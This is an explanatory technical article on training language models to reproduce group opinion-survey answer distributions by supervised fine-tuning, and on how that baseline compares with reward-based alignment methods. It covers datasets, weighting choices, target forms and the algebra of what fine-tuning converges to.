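# Supervised fine-tuning on group survey data as a baseline for reinforcement-based alignment

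## Survey data, groups and two ways to train on them

Supervised fine-tuning on group survey data trains a language model to copy the answers that particular groups gave to an opinion poll. A group is a set of respondents who share a trait, such as a country, a party or an income bracket. Researchers mostly use the method as a baseline for reinforcement learning, which scores a model's own outputs instead of supplying correct ones. They train one model with each method and check which comes closer to each group's views.

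The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked people in eight European countries whether Germany has too much influence over decisions in the European Union, too little, or about the right amount. In the published data file, *llm global opinions*, 86% of Greeks answered "too much" and 82% of Swedes "about right". Among Germans, 53% answered "about right", 30% "too little" and 13% "too much". What should a model trained on these answers say?

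If the eight countries are weighted equally, roughly 52% of respondents answer "about right" and 38% answer "too much". A model that always answered "about right" would agree with most Swedes but only one in ten Greeks. It could instead answer "too much" whenever the user asks about Greek opinion, or give each answer as often as people do, so that one in ten of its answers for Greece were "about right". The survey data can't be used to determine which of these behaviors is correct.

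The choice matters when reading papers on reward-based methods, which often report that supervised fine-tuning neglects minority groups. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, make that claim about a model they trained on only the most frequent answer to each question across all groups combined. Such a model can miss the Greeks' answer because its training data left that answer out, or because its input didn't indicate that the user meant Greece. The training algorithm would be the likely cause only if the model still missed the answer after both problems were fixed.

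### OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA

Most comparisons use two datasets, which the review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists as the widely used survey benchmarks in this area.

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a US dataset built from 15 polls that Pew ran on its American Trends Panel between 2017 and 2021. It holds 1,498 multiple-choice questions on subjects from guns to online privacy, and each poll had between about 2,500 and 10,200 respondents. For each question, the dataset includes the answer options in the pollsters' order and every respondent's answer, demographic details and survey weight (a number that corrects for kinds of people being over- or underrepresented in the sample). The weighted answers of everyone aged 65 or over, for example, give that group's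 response distribution, which is the share who chose each option. Twelve traits, including religion, income and party, yield 60 groups. The groups overlap, so a 70-year-old widowed Republican belongs to at least three. Santurkar and colleagues handle refusals separately because "Refused" has no place on a scale that runs from "a great deal" to "not at all".

GlobalOpinionQA compares opinions across countries. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, took 2,203 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, an international research project on beliefs and values. According to Anthropic's *Dataset Card for GlobalOpinionQA*, each record has four fields: the question, the answer options, the source survey, and a list of percentages for each country.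 An OpinionQA record holds much more. GlobalOpinionQA has no individual answers, so researchers can't split a country's respondents by age, and no respondent counts, so they can't tell from the file how precise a percentage is. Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that treating a country as one block hides a lot of disagreement within it.

The file also needs cleaning. A question about Sweden's Moderate Party covers only Sweden, so it can't be used to compare countries. Another, on whether military force defeats terrorism, has nine answer options that clearly come from several questions, and the US percentages are attached to the options about cooperating with other countries. India appears twice under a question on air pollution, once for a "current" national sample and once for an "old" one. A model trained on the uncleaned file would learn these mismatches along with the opinions.

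Neither team offered its dataset as a training target. Santurkar and colleagues offer theirs as a probe, "*not as a benchmark that should be indiscriminately optimized*", partly because a model that matched human opinion perfectly would also match human prejudice. Anthropic cautions that the surveys may have limited validity when applied to language models. Later work, including *APPA*, has optimised on both datasets anyway.

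### From an answer sheet to a trained model

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Given a survey question with lettered options, it puts some probability on "A", some on "B" and so on. Santurkar and colleagues take the probabilities of the option letters, ignore all other tokens and rescale the letters' probabilities to add up to one. If a model puts 0.60 on A, 0.15 on B and 0.05 on C, its distribution over the three answers is 75%, 19% and 6%. This distribution can differ greatly from a population's answers. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model that Durmus and colleagues tested put a probability of 1.35% on the economy, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*,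 have the model write its percentages out as text instead, which also works when a developer does not release the underlying probabilities.

**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** changes those probabilities using examples, each of which pairs a prompt with a target output. For each example, the algorithm slightly adjusts the model's internal weights to raise the probability the model gives the target. If the target for the question on Germany is "about right", each pass makes the other answers less probable. In distributional SFT, the target is a group's whole response distribution rather than a single answer, so the Greek target would be 86%, 4% and 10%. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) call training on survey data a promising way to get a model to reflect a population, but they doubt whether the gain would carry over to questions that weren't in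 the survey.

A **reward** is a number that scores an output after the model has produced it. Training with rewards therefore requires a way to rate answers, but no correct answer written in advance. The reward usually comes from a reward model, a separate network trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. Surveys allow a more direct method. In one of the tasks in *APPA*, the model writes out a distribution over the answer options, and each group's reward is higher the closer that distribution is to the group's own, which a small prediction model estimates from survey data. An aggregation rule, such as the average or the minimum, then combines the groups' rewards into the single number used for training.

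Three algorithms recur in the comparisons. **Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)** has the model produce outputs, collects their rewards, and raises the probability of outputs that earned more than expected. A second network, called the critic or value function, is trained alongside the model to estimate the expected reward. PPO limits how much each update can change the model, and a penalty usually keeps the model from drifting far from its starting point.

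**Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)** works much like PPO without the critic. It comes from the DeepSeekMath project (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). GRPO estimates the expected reward by drawing several outputs for the same prompt and comparing them. An output above the batch average gets a positive score, and one below it gets a negative score (*OR Else*, 2026). Suppose four outputs earn 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3. The mean is 0.6, so the reward term pushes the probability of the first output up and that of the last down, and doesn't push the middle two either way. Dropping the critic saves a lot of memory, since the critic is typically as large as the model being trained, but GRPO usually needs many more samples per prompt.

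**Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)** uses neither a critic nor a separate reward model. Its training data are pairs of outputs, one preferred and one rejected. For Greece, "too much" might be the preferred answer and "about right" the rejected one. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with the change measured against a fixed copy of the starting model. Like SFT, DPO learns from a fixed dataset, but it also trains the model away from the rejected output in each pair.

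### Why the baseline is also the starting point

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard order of training as supervised fine-tuning, then a reward model, then reinforcement learning with an algorithm such as PPO. The fine-tuned model is the reference that the reinforcement learning stage must stay close to, and DPO uses the same model as its fixed copy. One practical reason to fine-tune first is that reinforcement learning can only reward outputs the model already produces at least occasionally, so there is nothing to reward if the model never writes a readable set of percentages.

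So a team that has trained a reward-based model already has an SFT model, which is the obvious baseline. *APPA*, for example, starts with SFT, runs rounds of PPO from there, and uses the SFT model as a baseline.

The label "SFT against PPO" is a little misleading for such a test, because it compares SFT alone with SFT followed by PPO. An improvement shows that the second stage helped, but not whether more SFT would have helped as much. In *APPA*, the two stages also learn from different information, since SFT uses one pooled answer per question while PPO uses a reward based on each group's distribution. A gain there could come from the richer information, the algorithm, or both.

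### Minority groups and minority answers

"Minority" has two meanings in this literature. A minority group is a small share of the population or of the training data. A minority answer is one that only a smaller share of one group's members choose. For example, Greeks are a minority group in a pool of eight countries that includes Germany and France. The 10% of Greeks who think German influence is about right give a minority answer, even though it is the most popular answer in the pool.

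A model can represent a minority group but leave out the minority answer within it, as it would if it said "too much" every time someone asked about Greece. Santurkar and colleagues found this problem in text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. On most questions it put more than 99% of its probability on one option, and its answers were close to the modal (most common) views of liberals and moderates. It gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Judged by modal answers alone, it would have seemed highly representative of Democrats, although real Democrats disagree a good deal.

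A group's size only partly predicts how well it is represented. Sweden has about as many people as Greece, but the pooled answer fits Sweden better than any other country in the record. In OpinionQA, every model tested represented some groups poorly, including people aged 65 and over, who are a large part of the US population. Many studies therefore report results for the worst-served group, whatever its size.

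### Speaking for one group or matching a population

Sorensen and colleagues named the aims that the question about Germany raised. A model has *steerable pluralism* if its responses faithfully reflect whatever perspective it is told to take, such as that of a culture, a school of thought or a population. It has *distributional pluralism* if it is as likely to give each answer as people in a reference population are. (Their third kind, Overton pluralism, requires a single response to include all the reasonable answers and matters less for multiple-choice surveys.) Steering suits products that adapt to their users, while matching a distribution suits researchers who want to simulate a population or try out a questionnaire before paying for fieldwork. Matching a distribution requires someone to choose the population, and the model will voice harmful opinions about as often as people in that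 population hold them.

The two aims overlap when the perspective is a group, because its members may disagree. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) handle this by asking separately what the model should do with disagreement and whose answers count as the reference. Researchers can then tell a model the country and also require it to reproduce the spread of answers there, which is the most demanding target GlobalOpinionQA supports.

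Santurkar and colleagues point out that Democrats and Republicans answer questions about guns so differently that no single distribution can match both. A model that isn't told which party is meant will therefore misrepresent at least one of them, however it was trained. A model can also match the population as a whole and still be wrong about each group. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, where 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that swaps the two figures gets the overall 50% exactly right but is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group.

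Naming a group in the prompt does not always make a model's answers match the group's. About 31% of Russians call sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable and 42% call it acceptable. The model that Durmus and colleagues tested chose "unacceptable" 0.8% of the time by default. When told to answer as someone from Russia, it chose "unacceptable" 73.9% of the time and "acceptable" only 0.5%. The prompt changed the answers a lot, but the new distribution was also wrong and reads like a stereotype.

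### Two names to watch

GRPO also stands for Group Robust Preference Optimization, a method that Ramesh and colleagues introduced. It extends DPO by giving more weight during training to whichever group of people the model currently serves worst. In Group Relative Policy Optimization, a "group" is instead a batch of outputs for one prompt. The ambiguity arises in work on survey data, where Srewa and colleagues use "GRPO" to mean Group Robust Preference Optimization in their review of earlier work. From here on, "GRPO" means Group Relative Policy Optimization.

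"Baseline" has two meanings. In a comparison, it is the simpler method that a new one is meant to outperform. In reinforcement learning, it is the expected reward that the algorithm subtracts from an output's reward before deciding whether the output did well. Two papers use the second meaning, in passages that don't concern supervised fine-tuning. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes GRPO as estimating the baseline from group scores, and *Multi-hop Reasoning via Early Knowledge Alignment* (2025) uses the average reward of the sampled outputs as the baseline.

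## Turning survey answers into training targets

Supervised fine-tuning needs pairs of prompts and targets, which a developer has to build from the poll results. The developer must choose which respondents to count, how much weight to give them, how to handle refusals and very small groups, whether the prompt mentions a group, and whether the target is a single answer or the share of respondents who chose each answer. Papers often describe these choices in a sentence or less, although any of them can change the answer a model learns.

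### Whose answers count, and how much

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, calculate the share of a group that chose an answer by adding up the survey weights of the respondents who chose it and dividing by the weights of everyone in the group who answered the question. Suppose four people choose A, A, B and C and have weights of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 2. The fourth person has the largest weight because the pollster reached too few people like them. A raw count puts A at 50%, but the weighted shares are 25% for A, 25% for B and 50% for C. Santurkar and colleagues use the same formula and allow equal weights where a survey supplies none. Zhao, Dang and Grover (2024) work with OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA in *Group Preference Optimization*, and say only that they aggregate a group's responses and rescale them to add up to one.

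Survey weights correct the sample inside one poll. They don't settle how much each group should count when a developer pools several groups. Take a question with three options and a population of three groups:

| | Share of population | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group X | 70% | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Group Y | 20% | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Group Z | 10% | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| Pool, weighted by population | | 47% | 33% | 20% |
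| Pool, equal weight per group | | 30% | 33.3% | 36.7% |

Weighted by population, A gets 0.7 × 60 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.1 × 10 = 47% and is the most popular answer. With equal weights, the winner is C, which only a fifth of the population chose. If each group instead casts one vote for its most common answer, X votes for A, Y for B and Z for C, so the three answers tie. Counting respondents without weights gives a result that depends on how the pollster drew the sample. If the pollster had interviewed 400 people from X and 300 each from Y and Z, to get enough answers from the smaller groups, the raw totals would be 330 for A, 330 for B and 340 for C, and C would win.

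"The majority answer" is therefore ambiguous unless a paper states how it weights the groups. Srewa and colleagues define the label for their SFT baseline as the most frequent response across all groups, but don't give the weighting. Equal weights would fit the rest of their paper, which averages rewards that way, but "most frequent" could equally mean a count of people. Equal weights are also easier to use with GlobalOpinionQA, since the file has no respondent counts and a developer would have to get population figures elsewhere.

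OpinionQA adds a complication because its groups overlap. Zhao et al. and Suh et al. both use a list of 22 groups drawn from eight traits. The list includes the Northeast and the South but not the Midwest, and Protestants but not Catholics. If each listed group had one vote in the pool, some respondents would be counted eight times, but a moderate white Catholic man from the Midwest with some college education, a middling income and no party would be counted only three times. Jews, Hindus, atheists and Muslims would together have four of the 22 votes, or 18%, although they make up 4.2% of respondents in the 2021 poll that Suh et al. use for reference.

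If each group keeps its own target, the weighting between groups affects how much of the training goes to each group but no longer changes any target. Suh and colleagues built their training set, SubPOP, with separate targets for each group. It combines 3,229 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel with the 22 groups, which gives about 71,000 pairs, each matching a group with its distribution of responses to a question. Every group has the same number of pairs, so Muslims, at 0.7% of respondents, make up as much of the training data as white respondents, at 66.1%.

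The choice of questions also matters. Suh and colleagues removed questions with more than ten options, questions with redacted answers, and follow-ups that make sense only after an earlier question. They used GPT-4o to lightly reword the rest to suit a prompt. Like Zhao and colleagues, they used only the roughly 500 OpinionQA questions on which groups disagree most, which are also the questions where a pooled answer fits the fewest groups. Zhao and colleagues kept 14 of the 138 countries in GlobalOpinionQA to save computation.

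No country has survey answers for every question, so Srewa and colleagues use their small prediction model to fill the gaps. Every group then has a distribution for every question, but some are the model's guesses about people who weren't asked that question.

### Refusals and small samples

A developer can drop people who decline to answer, as Santurkar and colleagues do, or keep refusal as an option. Suh and colleagues keep it, so "Refused" is a fifth choice after "Very unlikely" and the model also learns how often a group refuses. The options in Srewa and colleagues' example prompt also end with "DK/Refused" (DK means "don't know").

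Keeping or dropping refusals can change a pooled label. Suppose a quarter of group Z refused to answer, nobody in X or Y refused, and Z's 10/20/70 split describes only the members who answered. If refusals are kept, Z's shares become 7.5% for A, 15% for B, 52.5% for C and 25% for refusal. The equal-weight pool is then 29.2% for A, 31.7% for B and 30.8% for C, so the label changes from C to B. Dropping the refusals keeps C as the label, but it assumes that the members who refused would have split like the rest of the group.

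Results from small groups have more random error. For a share near 50%, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25/n), where n is the number of respondents. With 1,000 respondents the margin is ±3.1 percentage points, and with 30 it is ±17.9. If only 30 members of Z answered, a result of 70% for C would be consistent with a true figure from about 54% to 86%.

An error of that size can also change which answer is most common. In group Y, 50% prefer B and 30% prefer C, but B would tie with or trail C in more than one in ten polls of 30 respondents. With 1,000 respondents, this would almost never happen.

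Uneven survey weights widen the margin of error further. A standard approximation for the effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares. For four people with weights of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 2, it is 16/5.5, or about 2.9 people.

Real groups are often this small. In the OpinionQA polls, a group that makes up 0.7% of respondents has between 18 and 71 members, so its margin of error ranges from about ±23 points in the smallest case to ±12 in the largest. Suh and colleagues measured the effect by resampling. For each group, they drew 1,000 new samples of the same size from its own respondents, with replacement, and compared each sample's answer distribution with the original. They measured the difference using the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much of one distribution has to move, and how far along the answer scale, to match another. The distance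 between identical distributions is 0.

The average distance was 0.012 for white respondents, 0.079 for Hindus and 0.089 for Muslims. Even a model that had learned the views of Muslim Americans exactly would appear to be off by roughly 0.089, because the survey itself is off by about that much. Atheists are an exception, with a distance of only 0.035 even though the paper lists them at 0.6% of respondents. They may agree with one another unusually often, or the printed share may be wrong.

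The obvious remedy is a minimum sample size, and Suh and colleagues do not describe one. However, a minimum would exclude minority groups. If the minimum were 100 people, a group that makes up 0.7% of respondents would need a poll of more than 14,000, which is larger than any in OpinionQA. *APPA* and similar papers would then have no results to report for that group.

*Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) treats the observed shares as a sample of the true distribution. On this view, a softer approach would be to give noisy targets less weight in training, or to move them partway towards the answers of a larger group. Moving them reduces the random error but also shrinks real differences between the smaller group and everyone else.

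### Whether the prompt names the group

If the prompt contains only the question, training on the three groups' modal answers pairs the same input with three different targets, A, B and C, and no single output matches all three. Adding the group's name to the prompt creates three different inputs, each with one answer the model can learn.

Santurkar and colleagues tested three ways of describing a group in a prompt, which later work adopted. The prompt can include an earlier survey question with its answer ("Which part of the United States do you currently live in?" and "Northeast"), a short biography ("I currently reside in the Northeast"), or an instruction to answer as if the model lived in the Northeast. Suh and colleagues train with the question-and-answer version, so one model covers all 22 groups and a developer can switch between them by changing a line of text.

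Zhao and colleagues train a separate copy of the model for each group, a baseline they call "SFT per group". The prompt contains only the survey question, and the developer selects a group by running its copy. They train each copy on only 15 questions for the smaller of their two models and 20 for the larger, because the paper is about adapting to a group from a handful of answers.

Srewa and colleagues train their model with a prompt that asks for higher scores for options "a typical group is more likely to choose", without specifying the group. The model can therefore give only one output per question, however detailed the survey data behind it. Comparing this baseline with the one in SubPOP would mix the effect of naming the group with the effect of the training target.

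A prompt can also describe one person. In *AlignSurvey*, Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) use training data that includes 411,174 individual records from American, European and Chinese surveys. To predict a group's attitudes, they have the model predict each member's stance from that person's demographic profile and then count the predictions. Individual records preserve combinations of traits, such as being young, rural, well-paid and Protestant, while a table of group percentages gives only a separate average for each of those four overlapping groups.

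### Five forms of target

The pooled majority label keeps the least information from the survey. For the example question, weighting the groups by population gives the target A, and the model is trained only on that label. This leaves out the most common answers in Y and Z, as well as the answers of the 40% of X who did not choose A. A question whose answers split 47/33/20 gets the same label as one whose answers split 98/1/1.

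Srewa and colleagues also don't make clear what the model is trained on. Their prompt requires one decimal per option or, in a second task, a ranking of all the options, but they don't explain how a single label is converted into either. Translated literally, the label A would become "1.00,0.00,0.00", which would mean that everyone agrees on A. For a ranking, the label determines only which option comes first.

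Using each group's modal answer as the target keeps the disagreement between groups, provided the prompt or a separate set of weights identifies the group. The target is A for X, B for Y and C for Z. The modal answer omits disagreement within a group and the size of the lead. Half of Y chose something other than B, but the target would be the same if all of Y had chosen B. Researchers call this a one-hot target because it is written as a list with a one for the chosen option and zeros for the others.

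Ordinary training examples can reproduce the shares if the question is repeated with different answers. For X, ten copies of the question would have A as the target six times, B three times and C once. With N copies, the rounding error is at most 1/(2N), which is one percentage point for 50 copies and half a point for 100. With 50 copies, an answer that fewer than 1% of a group chose would not appear at all. Zhao and colleagues instead draw answers at random in proportion to the group's distribution, which adds sampling noise. In 50 random draws from X, the share of A would have a standard deviation of about seven points around the true 60%.

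Training on the full response distribution takes only one example per group and question. The developer compares the model's probabilities for the option letters with the survey shares. Suh and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. For each option, they multiply the survey share by the logarithm of the survey share divided by the model's probability, and then add up the results. If the survey shares for X's options are 60%, 30% and 10% and the model gives them 40%, 40% and 20%, the sum is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.4) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.09. A perfect match would give zero. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) also trains on the probabilities of the first token the model would write, with countries as the groups.

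Even the full distribution omits the number of respondents, so a target from 30 people looks the same as one from 1,000. The KL divergence also ignores the order of the options. It penalizes probability wrongly placed on "somewhat likely" as much as the same amount wrongly placed on "very unlikely" if the two options have the same survey share and the same model probability. Suh and colleagues tried training on the Wasserstein distance instead, which accounts for the order. On held-out OpinionQA questions, models trained with either loss were about equally close to the survey by Wasserstein distance, so ignoring the order seems to have done little harm.

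Another weakness of targets tied to letters is that a model may favour one letter regardless of the answer it labels. Before fine-tuning, the chat version of Llama 2 that Suh and colleagues tested often put most of its probability on one option letter, such as "A". Lin and colleagues shuffle the options in their survey data so that no letter consistently goes with the same kind of answer. But shuffling also scrambles ordered scales, so Santurkar and colleagues don't do it by default.

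The developer can instead write the percentages out as text. X's target becomes the string "0.60,0.30,0.10", and the model learns it token by token like any other text. This matches the output format that Srewa and colleagues use for their rewards, but the training loss doesn't measure how close a wrong number is to the right one. If each digit is a separate token, the loss at the first decimal place of 0.60 depends only on the probability the model gives to 6, so giving the remaining probability to 5 is no better than giving it to 0. The model can also write too few numbers, or numbers that don't add up to one.

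A model trained to write out survey percentages may choose answers at different rates from the ones it writes. Its stated distribution for X may be a perfect 60/30/10, while its sampled distribution, meaning how often it chooses each option when asked the question repeatedly, is 100% A. Training on the written percentages directly changes only the stated distribution.

### SubPOP's test of three forms

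Suh and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-2-7B on the SubPOP questions using three types of target: each group's modal answer, repeated pairs, and the full distribution. The prompt always named the group. They measured the average Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and the survey's on new questions from OpinionQA and on 133 new questions from the General Social Survey, which a different pollster runs. A lower distance means the model's answers are closer to the survey's.

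| Target | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning, group named in the prompt | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Modal answer (one-hot) | 0.163 | 0.178 |
| Repeated pairs, 50 copies | 0.110 | 0.130 |
| Repeated pairs, 100 copies | 0.107 | 0.123 |
| Full distribution | 0.106 | 0.121 |

Training on modal answers, which discards minority answers, reduced the distance on OpinionQA by 0.010, against 0.067 for training on the full distribution, or about 15% of the gain. On the General Social Survey it achieved a third of the gain. The base model, groups and survey questions were the same in each case, so the form of the target probably explains the difference. However, the measure favours targets that include the share of people choosing each answer. A model trained on modal answers could be good at naming each group's most popular choice and still score badly.

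The evidence for a difference between copies and explicit shares is much less convincing. Suh and colleagues write that the difference exceeds the rounding error of the copies, but in their figures it is smaller. With 50 copies the gaps are 0.004 and 0.009, below the stated rounding error of 0.01. With 100 copies they are 0.001 and 0.002, below 0.005. The paper gives one figure for each form, with no spread across training runs, and gaps of a few thousandths could easily come from chance. The better argument for the full distribution is that it needs a fiftieth or a hundredth as many training examples.

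The SubPOP test didn't include the pooled majority label. Each one-hot target belonged to a named group, so even the weakest model in the table could learn that Democrats and Republicans answer differently. The baseline that Srewa and colleagues train can't learn this, so the 0.163 for modal answers isn't an estimate of its score.

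## What supervised fine-tuning converges to

Algebra can fill part of the gap left by the SubPOP test. Supervised fine-tuning minimises a known loss function, so we can solve for the minimum to find what a model would answer if training on a given set of targets ran to the end.

### The loss and its minimum

For one question, let p be the target shares and q the model's probabilities, with one number per option. The usual training loss is the cross-entropy:

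H(p, q) = −Σₖ pₖ ln qₖ

The loss is large when the model gives a low probability to an answer that many people chose. The KL divergence from the previous section, Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ/qₖ), is the forward KL, because the target comes first. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, give the relation between the two:

H(p, q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The extra term H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ is the entropy of the target, which measures how divided the respondents are and doesn't depend on the model. For group X, whose answers split 60/30/10, the entropy is 0.90. A model that answers 40/40/20 has a forward KL of 0.09 and a cross-entropy of 0.99. Training lowers both by the same amount until the KL reaches zero and q equals p.

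Now suppose several targets share one prompt, and target i makes up a fraction wᵢ of the training examples for it. The combined loss is

Σᵢ wᵢ H(pᵢ, q) = −Σₖ (Σᵢ wᵢ pᵢₖ) ln qₖ = H(p̄, q)

where p̄ is the weighted average of the targets. The separate targets have dropped out and only their average remains, so the loss is lowest when q equals that average.

The result also covers single answers, since each is a target with 100% on one option. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, prove that drawing a fresh answer from the distribution on every pass through the data gives the same expected loss as training on the full distribution, but with more random variation during training. They tested this on small photographs that many people had labelled. The loss against all the human labels was 0.505 with freshly drawn answers, 0.510 with full distributions and 0.728 with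 majority labels. The gap between the first two figures could easily be due to chance. When they kept each drawn answer for 50 passes instead of redrawing it every time, the loss rose to 0.669, presumably because the network began to memorise those answers.

Fine-tuning on individual survey records works the same way. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) describes fine-tuning on single respondents' answers, each paired with a demographic profile. People with the same profile share a prompt, so the model should learn how their answers are distributed. The researchers then sample its answers at a temperature of 0.6, which makes the most likely answers even more likely. A model that had learned X's 60/30/10 exactly would answer 73/23/4 at that temperature, so minority answers would be underrepresented because of the sampling rather than the training.

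### Where each target leads

If the prompt names the group and the target is the full distribution, each prompt has only one target, so the model tends towards that group's distribution. If nothing names the group, the model tends towards a mixture of all the groups' distributions, weighted by each group's share of the training data. Training on a pooled majority label drives the model towards a single answer, because the loss is then −ln q, where q is the probability the model gives that answer, and it keeps falling as q approaches 100%.

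Total variation distance measures how far each outcome is from each group. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares, which equals the smallest fraction of answers that would have to change for them to match. The population mixture of 47/33/20 differs from X's 60/30/10 by 13, 3 and 10 points, so the distance is 0.13. For scale, *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) used 59 four-option Pew questions on economics. An even split across the options was 0.271 away from real respondents on average, and the written estimates of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, were 0.142 away.

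The table gives the distances for the three example groups if training reaches its minimum:

| Target | Group named? | Output (A/B/C) | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full distributions | Yes | Each group's own | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Modal answers | Yes | A for X, B for Y, C for Z | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Full distributions, population weights | No | 47/33/20 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Full distributions, equal weights | No | 30/33/37 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
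| Modal answers, population weights | No | 70/20/10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Pooled majority label | No | 100/0/0 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

Every row uses supervised fine-tuning, yet the distance for Z ranges from 0 to 0.90. Replacing the pooled label with the population mixture lowers it from 0.90 to 0.50 without giving the model any information about groups, and naming the group lowers it to 0. The pooled label also fits X poorly. The distance to a single answer is always one minus the share who chose it, so X's distance is 0.40 because 40% of X chose something other than A.

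Naming the group can't make up for a poor training target. A model that is told to answer for Y but has learned only Y's most common answer is 0.50 away from Y's answer distribution, while the equal-weight mixture, which is the same whichever group is named, is 0.17 away.

### The limit for a model that isn't told the group

The distributions of X and Z are 0.60 apart. By the triangle inequality, any single output's distances to X and Z must add up to at least 0.60, so at least one of them is 0.30 or more. The output 35/25/40, halfway between X and Z, reaches that limit, with distances of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.30 to X, Y and Z.

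The limit comes from the survey answers, so it applies to a model trained with PPO, GRPO or DPO. If a paper reported a worst-group distance below 0.30 on this question, its model must have been able to tell the groups apart.

Supervised fine-tuning can reach the limit too. If half the training examples come from X, half from Z and none from Y, the mixture is exactly 35/25/40. An unconditioned reward-based model that cut the worst distance from 0.50 to 0.30 would therefore only match supervised fine-tuning with these sampling weights. The right weights differ from question to question, so a developer would have to calculate them from the survey each time. Equal weights are much simpler and reduce the worst distance to 0.33.

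The mixture is the best single output only under forward KL. If a model gave X's 60/30/10 to everyone, its population-weighted average total variation distance would be 0.14, against about 0.20 for the mixture, although its distance from Z would be 0.60. A baseline trained on one measure and scored on another can therefore look worse than a rival trained directly on the scoring measure.

### A loss on the option letters

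Developers can apply the loss in two places. One is the probabilities the model gives to the option letters. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (Cao, Liu and colleagues) does this with a prompt that asks how someone from a named country would answer a question. The loss is the forward KL from that country's survey shares to the model's probabilities for the valid letters. The paper minimises it with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the original ones.

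The training data were 6,841 pairs of a country and a question from the World Values Survey, covering 46 countries and 150 questions. The test data came from eight African countries, eleven countries with medium-sized economies, and a separate set of questions about politics. Scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match. (The measure is one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL.)

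The average score of seven models with 7 to 32 billion parameters rose from 0.71 to 0.82 after training. Their individual scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.77 before training and only from 0.80 to 0.83 afterwards. This fits the derivation, in which the endpoint depends on the target rather than the starting model. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.88 to 0.89 on questions it was trained on when they were applied to new countries, but only about 0.78 on new questions. The derivation covers only prompts in the training set, so performance on new questions depends on how well the model generalises.

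Cao and colleagues also swapped the country in the test prompts for a random one. The average score fell only to 0.79, so about three-quarters of the gain remained. The paper reports a 16.7% drop, but its scores imply about 3%. A model given no country would probably do better than one given a wrong country, so the true benefit of naming the country may be even smaller. The models' answers also varied less between countries than the real survey answers did, with or without fine-tuning. These group-conditioned models were trained on full distributions, yet they still behave partly like the mixture on new data.

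The same paper's comparison of loss functions isn't evidence that KL is the better loss. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.82 with the KL loss and 0.78 with a cross-entropy loss. But the two losses have identical gradients when they use the same full distribution and the same set of letters, so they should produce the same model apart from random variation. The cross-entropy version presumably used a different target, such as a single answer, but the paper doesn't define it.

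### A loss on written percentages

Fine-tuning can instead apply the loss to text. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) includes prompts for the percentage of people in a group who would choose each option, as well as prompts for the model to imagine being a member of the group. For the percentages, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy on each token of the target string.

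The derivation still holds, but it now averages over strings rather than the numbers in them. If the prompt names group X, the model tends to write the one target string. If the prompt names no group and the training data contain each group's string in proportion to its population, the model tends to write X's string 70% of the time, Y's 20% and Z's 10%. Nothing in this training teaches it to write "0.47,0.33,0.20".

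The measured distances then depend heavily on how the evaluator reads the answers. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, would return X's figures every time, giving distances of 0, 0.40 and 0.60. Averaging many sampled strings would recover the mixture, giving distances of 0.13, 0.27 and 0.50. Grief-Albert and colleagues use a single greedy answer for chat models and an average of several answers for base models (those without chat training). A developer who wants the model to state the mixture has to compute it first and use it as the training target.

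Ordinary token loss ignores how far off a wrong number is, so a number further from the target can get a lower loss if more of its digits match, as *Advancing Sequential Numerical Prediction in Autoregressive Models* (2025) points out. For example, if the target is 0.60, 0.90 is off by 30 percentage points but has one correct decimal digit, while 0.59 is off by one point and has none. According to *DEL* (2026), GPT, Llama, Qwen and other popular model families all use this loss.

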